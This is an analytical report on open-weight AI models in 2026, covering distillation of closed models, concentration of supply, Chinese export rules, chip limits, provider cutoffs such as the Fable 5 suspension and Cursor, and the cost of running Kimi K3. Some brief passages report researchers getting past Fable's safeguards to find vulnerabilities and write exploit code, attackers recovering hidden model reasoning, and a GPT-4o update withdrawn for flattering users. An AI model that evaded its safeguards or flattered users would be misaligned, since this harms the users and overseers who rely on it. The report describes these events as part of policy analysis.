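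In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%. Anthropic restricted how customers could reuse or edit the context around Claude's protected reasoning, and prevented older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of a campaign. The company puts the share of false alarms below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

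These are Anthropic's measurements of its own service, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that they cannot show whether the distillers gave up or went elsewhere. Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Some legitimate developers had to rewrite their software, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

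At least some distillers seem to have gone elsewhere. Sources told reporters that Anthropic's restrictions pushed the Chinese developers towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. *DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had already blocked the accounts in one campaign by July 28 and later linked a core part of it to people associated with Moonshot. That campaign ended before Astra was on sale, so any training on Astra's answers must have relied on later access. OpenAI has since strengthened its models too. In its internal tests, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from the original Astra 54.0% of the time and from GPT-6.2 Astra 0.2%.

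By November there were signs of strain in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with the loss of visible reasoning. But the United States had also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, which is the reason reported for Zhipu's delayed releases. When a developer loses access to both chips and the model it was learning from, there is no way to tell which loss slowed it.

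### Can the followers go on without a teacher?

The second claim of the counterweight argument requires producers that do not depend on the leader. A company that distils costs little to keep in business and is close behind the leaders, which helps customers who want low prices. But it depends on the leaders continuing to sell access to their best models, and it will not overtake them by imitation alone.

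The Chinese developers have not depended on any single leader so far. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's skill at cybersecurity, and when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, it switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Competition among the leading companies therefore protects developers that copy their models, because a developer cut off by one company can turn to another. If one company had a monopoly, developers would have no alternative, and the company could keep its best model off the market. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Distillation is therefore a better check when several companies already share the frontier than when one company has the monopoly that open models are supposed to prevent.

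Follower labs do make progress that copying cannot explain. Moonshot had to train its own very large base model for K3, and DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours to train the base model behind R1. DeepSeek is also adapting its software to Huawei's chips, which makes it less dependent on American hardware. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro beat Astra on one coding test, but no independent tester has confirmed this, and a distilled model can beat its teacher on one test after extra training on that kind of task.

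Other evidence points to a broader dependence. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to improve its training environments and research new model designs, and Zhipu used it to write exercises, filter data and judge answers. Hiding Claude's reasoning does not prevent this, because the customer needs only good engineering work from the model. Stricter account checks would prevent it if they kept the customer out.

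Chinese developers would keep their existing models even if every American company succeeded in shutting them out, and they could go on training new ones, probably more slowly. They could also distil each other's models. Anyone who holds a model's weights can read its exact probabilities and use the original form of distillation, without an account that someone could block. American companies already distil Chinese open models into specialised ones of their own. Distilling open models can keep open developers close to the best open model, but it can't give them skills that only closed models have.

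## Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and others: who produces open models

Distillation can spread skills among the developers of open models, but someone still has to pay for each new base model and publish its weights. At the end of 2026, about a dozen companies were publishing weights. The strongest open models came from a few Chinese companies, which are subject to the same government and compete for the same scarce chips. Meta and Alibaba, two of the richest publishers, had begun to keep their best models closed.

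### Which weights are public

The table gives a recent model from each of the main producers whose weights anyone can download.

| Developer | Country | Model | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Pro | April 2026 |
| MiniMax | China | M3 | by July 2026 |
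| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8-27B | mid-2026 |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | December 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling 2 Mini | November 2026 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Glimmer | August 2026 |
| Google | United States | Gemma 4 | April 2026 |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss | August 2025 |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 |

According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing the weights, much as it had done with Kimi K3.

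Alibaba's entry is a small model because the company no longer publishes its best one. Its Qwen family is among the most downloaded in the world, but Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba released its latest flagship without weights. Tom's Hardware identifies that model as Qwen 4, which customers can use only through Alibaba's service. Alibaba had already kept an earlier top model closed by April. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* attributes that decision to company strategy rather than government pressure, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing. Tencent, which has published weights before, released its Hy4 model in November, but Ding and Anderson do not mention downloadable weights.

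OpenAI, Google and Meta publish some models but keep stronger ones closed. American small models are competitive, with Inkling 2 Mini scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index, the same as Qwen 3.8-27B. Amazon's Ergo is closer to the top but also trails Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron series, and the start-up Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025, partly from Nvidia, to build open models in the United States. In Europe, Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under a permissive licence, but Alderson notes that it has attached varying conditions to the commercial use of its models.

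If one of these companies stopped releasing models, outsiders could not rebuild its model from what it had published. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the training-data information that the open-source definition requires. Some releases are more complete, such as a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and published with its weights, data and training code, but the consortium does not compete at the frontier.

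### How concentrated the supply is

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If s_i is the market share of producer i, written as a fraction, then

H = Σ s_i²

A monopoly gives 1, and ten producers of equal size give 0.1. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal producers that would be just as concentrated. (Competition authorities often write shares as percentages, which makes a monopoly 10,000.)

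Suppose three Chinese companies have 30%, 25% and 20% of a market, an American company has 15% and a French one 10%. Counting companies,

H = 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.225

which is as concentrated as a market with 4.4 equal companies. Counting countries,

H = 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.595

which corresponds to only 1.7 equal countries. The buyers in this market have a fair choice of companies but depend heavily on one state.

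Longpre and colleagues applied the index to Hugging Face, the American site where most developers publish their weights. They used its full download history from June 2020 to August 2025. After dropping models with fewer than 200 downloads, they had 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download per user per day. Their main results leave out downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software fetches many of those automatically. Four of the nine authors worked at Hugging Face.

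| Origin of the model | Share of downloads, 2020–2025 | Share, August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals without an affiliation | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of all open-model downloads. By the last year of the data, China had overtaken the United States with a 17.1% share, of which DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen made up 14.2 percentage points.

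The index started at about 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries in 2021. (Longpre and colleagues list the two figures in the opposite order, which must be a slip, because grouping companies by country can only raise the index.) Both figures fell as hobbyists began adapting image generators such as Stable Diffusion, and concentration rose again in 2025 as a few Chinese models took a larger share of downloads.

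Download counts make the supply of base models look more varied than it is. The most downloaded developer in the final year, with 16.4% of downloads, was lmstudio-community, which repackages other people's models to run on ordinary computers. Many of the individuals in the table also publish adaptations. Half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with 406 million weights or fewer, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

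The data end before the releases of 2026, but usage figures suggest that Chinese companies have since come to supply a larger share of strong models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026, measured in tokens, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek overtook Google in number of requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Transpacifica concluded in July that Chinese laboratories supplied practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models.

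That is still competition among half a dozen companies. Alderson worries about how long it will last, because he thinks the rising cost of training could leave only a handful of producers worldwide, or Beijing might merge its developers into one or two, as it has done with companies in rail, nuclear power and telecoms. He also acknowledges that faster hardware could make a good enough model cheaper to train over time, which would let more companies in.

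### Why a company gives a model away

A developer that publishes weights gives up the profit it could have made as the model's only seller. Publishing pays if

G > R − r

where R is the profit from selling the model exclusively, r is the profit left once other hosts compete, and G is what publication adds to the rest of the business. Suppose, for illustration, that R is $400 million, r is $150 million and G is $300 million. Publishing costs the company $250 million and brings in $300 million. If its next model is so good that R rises to $700 million and the other two figures stay the same, publishing costs $550 million, and the company should keep that model closed. A developer therefore has the weakest reason to publish when its model is close to the best.

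The source of G differs between companies. Nvidia earns money from chips whichever model runs on them. Alibaba and Amazon rent out computers that customers use to run open models, so they can profit from models they give away. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no comparable business, and for them G is mostly reputation. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing their weights and designs but won trust, worldwide adoption and brand recognition. An American company that would never send its data to Beijing can run a Chinese model on its own machines. Open publication probably also helps with recruiting, because engineers can inspect a laboratory's work before joining. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights with a 47-page report on how it had trained the model and what had gone wrong.

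Publishing a model helps a company's reputation most when the company is new. Once customers know the company, publishing another model helps less, while selling it exclusively may be worth much more. Meta and Alibaba both began keeping top models closed after years of publishing them.

### Meta's change of course

In his 2024 post, Zuckerberg gave business reasons for publishing Llama as well as political ones. Meta earned its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, as Meta's apps had long depended on Apple's rules for the iPhone. If many developers built on Llama, Meta would benefit from their tools and improvements.

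Meta's position then changed. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. That summer Meta hired Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, to lead a new laboratory. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Meta released the new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing its weights.

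Meta's original reasons for publishing its models explain the reversal fairly well. A company needs a strong model of its own to avoid depending on a competitor, but it does not have to publish that model. By 2026 Meta could also adapt open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. After spending far more on chips and staff, it had more to gain from an exclusive product. These explanations are inferred from Meta's circumstances, and concern about misuse may also have mattered.

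Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg used the release to call for lower American barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times. Meta kept Muse Spark closed and now decides model by model whether to release weights, so people who build on its open models cannot count on the next one being open.

### Beijing's policy on open release

Chinese companies publish weights with their government's encouragement. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness", according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Webster cautions against reading that line alone, because Xi called for security and control in his next point. He writes that the Chinese government knows the two aims can conflict and insists on both.

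Ten days earlier, reports had emerged that China's commerce ministry was talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the meetings also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and that two of the people who described the talks said the limits could apply to open models.

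The ministry published a draft on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of exports that China bans or licenses. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by an American law firm, sets out which models the licensing rules would cover. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

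- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had met the first condition by 20 October, but four had met the second, including Kimi K3. The third could apply to many more, because a model might qualify through its safety, training efficiency or usage, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), so its next generation would be well above the size limit.

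The draft is lenient toward open release. According to the ministry's explanation, reprinted in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a company that wants to publish a restricted model gets an automatic licence almost as soon as it files. The rules do not cover technology that is already public. Installing a restricted model on machines abroad counts as an export, but selling access over the internet does not. A company that installs the model on its own overseas cloud can also get an automatic licence.

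The automatic licence covers restricted technologies but not prohibited ones, which include AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. A later, very capable open model might come close to that description. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have already reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their recent models, after a series of official signals about the risks.

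Part of the policy took effect at once, and since 16 October Chinese companies have had to register before transferring or licensing any of the listed technologies abroad. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list, and thinks the ministry wants the data to help it decide what to license. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an announcement by an account linked to state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open releases by 22 October. Moonshot published the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks later, so the new rules did not prevent the open release of a model that large.

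The consultation closed on 15 November. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, called the revision routine and repeated the promise of "immediate approval upon filing". Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant at Ankura China Advisors, told The Straits Times that the revision was "more than routine maintenance". The promise may well be sincere, since open models have given China influence at little cost to the state. But officials could later refuse the licences they grant automatically this year, without needing a new law.

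Chinese developers would also find it hard to escape the rules by moving. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had relocated to Singapore, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. The draft would bring similar sales under export licensing. Chinese open models give users in Europe or India good protection against an American cut-off, but the supply of new ones depends on the Chinese government.

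### Chips and the rental routes

Developers of open models need the same advanced chips as their closed rivals, and Chinese developers have trouble getting them. Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the draft's threshold. Chinese developers could get round American export limits by renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. In the autumn of 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia and the data-centre company Megaspeed, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware, drawing on Bloomberg and Reuters, reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity that developers such as Zhipu reportedly need.

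Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax compete for customers, but a single decision in Washington can slow all three. This weakens the claim that the open producers are independent of one another. An index that counts them as separate companies does not measure this shared risk.

The main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, whose chips DeepSeek is adopting. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when running models. The Huawei chip also has half the memory and about a fifth of the memory bandwidth.

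A rough calculation gives the scale of the problem. At the higher precision common in training, the Ascend chip performs 10^15 operations a second. Suppose a developer runs its chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and gets 30% of their top speed. Each chip completes

10^15 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 2.6 × 10^21 operations

so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 39,000 chips, and one the size of China's largest so far takes about 7,700. A rich company could conceivably assemble the larger number, if Huawei can make enough chips and the software can keep them working together. But developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and other Chinese companies want the same ones.

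### Narrower licences

A more restrictive licence can limit the competition among hosts that keeps open models cheap. Moonshot has tightened its terms in two steps. Kimi K2.6's licence required very large products to display the model's name. Kimi K3's licence kept a similar requirement and added one for hosts, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* explains. A company that sells access to language models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Companies that build K3 into their own products are exempt from this condition, as are marketplaces that only relay requests to another host. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence has the same two conditions.

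These terms change little for most users. Permission is required only of large hosts, which have enough chips to offer K3 to many customers at a low price. Moonshot can ask them for a share of the revenue or refuse permission. This raises r, its profit after publication in the earlier formula. Moonshot may need that profit to keep publishing, because it has no advertising or cloud business to pay for its next training run.

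Alderson points out that DeepSeek's terms have become more permissive, but Longpre and colleagues found a general shift toward less openness. More publishers now require users to accept conditions or give their details before downloading, as Meta did with Llama. Models whose makers disclosed and shared their training data made up 40% of downloads in 2025, down from 79% in 2022.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

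Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, and much of the software for running open models downloads the weights from it automatically. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the site for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia already supplied most of the chips on which open models run, published its own models and had invested in Reflection. The purchase would also make it the owner of the main site where its customers find other developers' models.

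Nvidia's interest in selling chips gives it a good reason to keep its promise, but only for models that run on its hardware. As DeepSeek and others adapt their models to Huawei's chips, Nvidia would own a site, Hugging Face, that distributes models meant for a competitor's hardware. It could make those models harder to find without removing them. An American order to take down Chinese models would bind Hugging Face whoever owned it.

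Developers can also distribute weights outside Hugging Face. Alibaba runs a similar site in China called ModelScope, and any developer can use file-sharing, as Mistral did with Mixtral. Without Hugging Face, users would mainly lose convenience and an easy way to check that a copy is genuine.

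## Claude Fable 5 and Cursor: when a provider withdraws access

Anyone who has saved a copy of an open model can keep using it whatever its developer decides, while customers of a closed model depend on the seller. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 for every customer, three days after its release, and customers waited 18 days for the government to lift the order. In August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying the coding tool Cursor, but reversed the decision before the cutoff took effect. Downloaded weights protect well against a sudden cutoff but are much less useful when the provider gives long notice. In both cases most customers could switch to another closed model that was better than any open one.

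### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defending computer networks.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

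The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.7, could produce the exploit code. If that is right, the order denied Anthropic's customers a capability that anyone could get from an open model, which the government could not recall. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, although other laboratories could repeat the test.

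Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a commercial product, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models if a law set out a fair and transparent procedure.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day with a new filter. The filter stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, by Frenkel and Swanson, describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed the conditions Anthropic had agreed to, such as working with the government on standards for future models. He reserved the right to reconsider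 if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Claude Opus 4.8 was a good substitute for most customers. It scored only four points below Fable on the Intelligence Index and above every open model. But another American supplier offered limited protection to customers worried about the American government. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. OpenAI complied, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers" (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026).

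The order also created work for companies that use AI but don't develop it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised them to consider whether they need controls to determine their own users' nationality.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor is an AI coding tool whose maker, Anysphere, lets developers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and agreed in June to buy Anysphere for $60 billion. It wanted a coding agent to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Fortune (2026). The purchase closed on 14 August.

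Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end its contract with Cursor on 12 November. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It wrote that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, but said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

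Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by opening their own OpenAI accounts and connecting them at standard prices, but Cursor would have been unable to include the models in its service. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) described the decision as turning access to models into "a competitive instrument".

On 12 November OpenAI extended the supply without setting a new end date. On 2 December the two companies announced an agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds the whole GPT-6 family. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement also strengthens the protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. The companies did not publish those protections or the price. Cursor's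 main loss was about three months with GPT-6 Astra, which joined its own range of models only with the December agreement.

OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind, beyond mentioning technical progress by the two teams. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI.

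### Why providers cut customers off

Providers have also withdrawn access for other reasons. The table sorts the main cases of 2025 and 2026 by cause.

| Cause | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial rivalry | Windsurf, June 2025 | Anthropic ended most of its direct supply of Claude to this competitor of Cursor at less than five days' notice, amid reports that OpenAI would buy it. Supply resumed after a different company bought Windsurf in July. |
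| Commercial rivalry | OpenAI, August 2025 | Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, but still allowed safety tests and benchmarking. |
| Customer's nationality | Chinese-controlled companies, September 2025 | Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from China or other countries where it does not sell, wherever those companies operate. |
| Government order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. |
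| Government order | US federal agencies, March 2026 | The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could have kept agencies from using Claude. |
| Safety | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it made the model flatter users. |
| Retirement | GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, restored it for paying users after complaints, and removed it again in February 2026. |

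The causes can overlap. The Fable order singled out people by nationality, but it came from a government and rested on a safety concern.

Open weights are a good defence against a commercial rival that withdraws access. Windsurf could get Claude only from Anthropic or from a cloud company that Anthropic had licensed, but many hosts can sell the same open model, and none of them controls the others. The developer of an open model can still become a competitor and tighten the licence, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, but the change affects only later models.

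Nationality matters even less for access to open weights. A company in Singapore with a Chinese parent may be unable to buy Claude, but it can download open-weight models from DeepSeek or OpenAI and run them on its own machines. The drawback is that those models are not as good as Claude.

How well open weights protect a customer from a government order depends on where the customer is. An American order cannot remove weights from a computer in Brazil. It can bind an American host, and American customers have to obey it even if they have their own copy of the weights.

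In the Pentagon case, the customer was the government, which disagreed with Anthropic about how the military could use Claude in warfare. Anthropic sued over the label. A judge later threw out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models Fable 5* (2026). If the military had used an open model, no supplier could have enforced limits on its use. So the insurance that open models provide also protects a customer against a developer's ethical objections.

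Safety withdrawals raise a similar problem. If OpenAI had published the weights of the GPT-4o update it withdrew for being too flattering, anyone could have kept running it. People who hold a model's weights can refuse a correction even when the developer is right to make it.

The simplest case is when a provider retires a model. Suppose a laboratory has spent months checking that the model classifies its reports correctly. If it can only use the model through the provider, it must repeat the checks on a new one. If the laboratory has the weights, it can keep using the tested version for as long as it can run it.

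### What a ready substitute is worth

A company that wants this protection has to prepare before the cutoff. Otherwise it must choose a model, rewrite its instructions and test the results while its work stands still. Suppose that

- q is the chance of a cutoff in a given year;
- L is the daily loss while the company has no working model;
- D is the number of days it needs to switch without preparation;
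- h is the share of the daily loss that remains once a weaker open model is doing the work;
- K is the yearly cost of keeping a tested open model ready.

If a prepared company can switch in one day, and the cutoff lasts at least D days, preparation saves

S = L × (1 − h) × (D − 1)

per cutoff, and it pays if q × S is greater than K.

Take a company with a daily loss of $20,000 that needs 15 days to switch. The open model leaves it with a quarter of the loss, and the chance of a cutoff is 10% a year. All of these numbers are illustrative. Preparation then saves

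20,000 × 0.75 × 14 = $210,000

per cutoff, or an average of $21,000 a year. If an engineer who costs $1,000 a day spends four days each quarter testing the newest open model, K is $16,000, so the preparation is worth it, but only just. It stops paying if the chance of a cutoff falls below about 7.6%.

The amount that preparation saves depends heavily on the length of notice. With 76 days' notice, as Cursor had, an unprepared company finishes switching two months before the cutoff, so preparation saves nothing. With five days, roughly what Windsurf had, an unprepared company goes ten days without a model, and preparation saves $150,000. With no notice, as in the Fable case, preparation saves the full $210,000.

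A second closed provider may be better insurance. Suppose its model would leave the company with only 5% of the daily loss and costs the same to keep ready. It then saves

20,000 × 0.95 × 14 = $266,000

per cutoff, unless the same event takes out both providers. The open model is the better choice only if that happens in more than about a fifth of cutoffs. This is unlikely for an American firm that fears a quarrel with one supplier. A foreign firm that fears an order from Washington has much more reason to expect it, because the same government can reach Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

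Preparation also weakens a provider's threat to cut off access. In the first 15 days of a sudden cutoff, the unprepared company loses $300,000 and the prepared one loses $90,000. A provider that threatens a cutoff to get a higher price or stricter terms can therefore demand much less from the prepared company. As with prices, the substitute helps even if the company never uses it.

### Cursor's own model

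Anysphere had begun to reduce its dependence on other companies' models before SpaceX bought it. In March 2026 it launched a coding model, Composer 2, without naming the model it was built on. Within hours a developer discovered that the base was Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, and Anysphere confirmed this. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that, according to Anysphere, about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Anysphere's own training. Moonshot said that Cursor had used K2.5 through the host Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

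Tunguz rated Composer 2 close to the best models at an eighth of the price. He said an American company had chosen a Chinese base because the leading American open models averaged eight months old at the time, and the Chinese ones seven weeks.

If OpenAI had gone through with the cutoff, Composer 2 would have kept working, because OpenAI had no control over it and Moonshot could not take back K2.5. Cursor could still have offered its own cheap model, along with any models other companies were willing to sell it.

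However, Composer 2 could not replace OpenAI's models for developers who preferred them, and it gave Cursor no access to Astra. To get a better base model, Cursor would need another release from Moonshot or the resources of a company like SpaceX, which said in June that it had been training a model jointly with Cursor for some months. Having its own model may have helped Cursor in its talks with OpenAI, but neither company has said so.

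Anysphere's model also did not protect the company from the consequences of being sold. The change of owner gave OpenAI the right to cancel, and OpenAI objected to SpaceX rather than to anything Cursor had done.

### Limits of the insurance

A stored model does not improve, and by November 2026 Moonshot had released at least four models newer than K2.5. A coding model becomes outdated especially quickly because programmers adopt tools that did not exist when its developer trained it. The holder can fine-tune it on newer material, as Anysphere did with K2.5, but that takes skilled staff and money. A company that relies on an old copy for years will fall further and further behind competitors that use current models.

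Most companies also need someone else's machines to run a large model. Keeping a server with eight advanced chips on standby, at an illustrative $2.50 per chip per hour, costs

8 × 2.50 × 8,760 = $175,200

a year, more than eight times the average yearly saving in the example. The company would do better to open an account with a host and use it only when necessary. That leaves it dependent on the host, although it can move the same weights to another one. The host brings terms of its own. Microsoft's *FW Kimi K2.5*, the model's entry in its cloud catalogue, tells customers that Microsoft and Fireworks will share data, and that they must judge for themselves whether this meets their legal obligations.

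Hosts may also run short of capacity. If a government order disabled several closed models at once, thousands of companies would turn to the same few hosts on the same day. Moonshot paused new Kimi K3 subscriptions in July even without such an emergency. A company can reserve capacity in advance, but then it pays for idle chips.

Foreign weights carry a legal risk as well. Depending on its terms, the ban on Chinese models that White House officials floated in July could make it illegal for Cursor to sell a model derived from Kimi, even though Cursor would still have the weights. An American company can avoid this risk by keeping an American open model such as Amazon's Ergo ready, but it has to accept a longer lag behind the frontier.

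## Companies, governments and private users: who gains power from open models

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but running it takes a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars, so what people gain from open models depends on what they already have. Large companies with plenty of routine work and engineers to adapt a model can rely less on the leading developers. Governments can easily afford the hardware, and some want to run open models for war or surveillance. Most private users get cheaper services from companies that host the models, or run a much weaker model on their own computers.

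### The cost of running Kimi K3

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is another word for weights. A computer has to hold all of them in fast memory while it answers. The number of bytes it needs is

memory = weights × bits per weight / 8

K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits per weight, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, a coarser rounding that can cause some loss of accuracy. With 192 gigabytes of memory per accelerator (a chip built for AI work), the weights need at least 15 accelerators at 8 bits or 8 at 4 bits. Smaller models need far less memory.

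| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Smallest suitable machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | server with 8 accelerators |
| Apertus, the Swiss public model | 70 billion | 35 GB | one accelerator |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | laptop with 32 GB |
| a model for phones | 4 billion | 2 GB | recent phone |

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 896 "experts", or separate blocks of weights. It uses only 16 at a time, which greatly reduces the arithmetic, but all 896 must stay in memory because the next token may need any of them. Bloomberg's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors* reports that K3 has the highest ratio of stored to active weights on record.

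Eight accelerators would leave little memory for the users' own text, which can run to a million tokens per conversation. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, by the Chinese technology columnist 快刀青衣 (2026), reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64. The column estimates that these would cost about 17 million yuan, or $2.4 million, and draw nearly 45 kilowatts. These are one writer's estimates, but $37,500 per accelerator is plausible.

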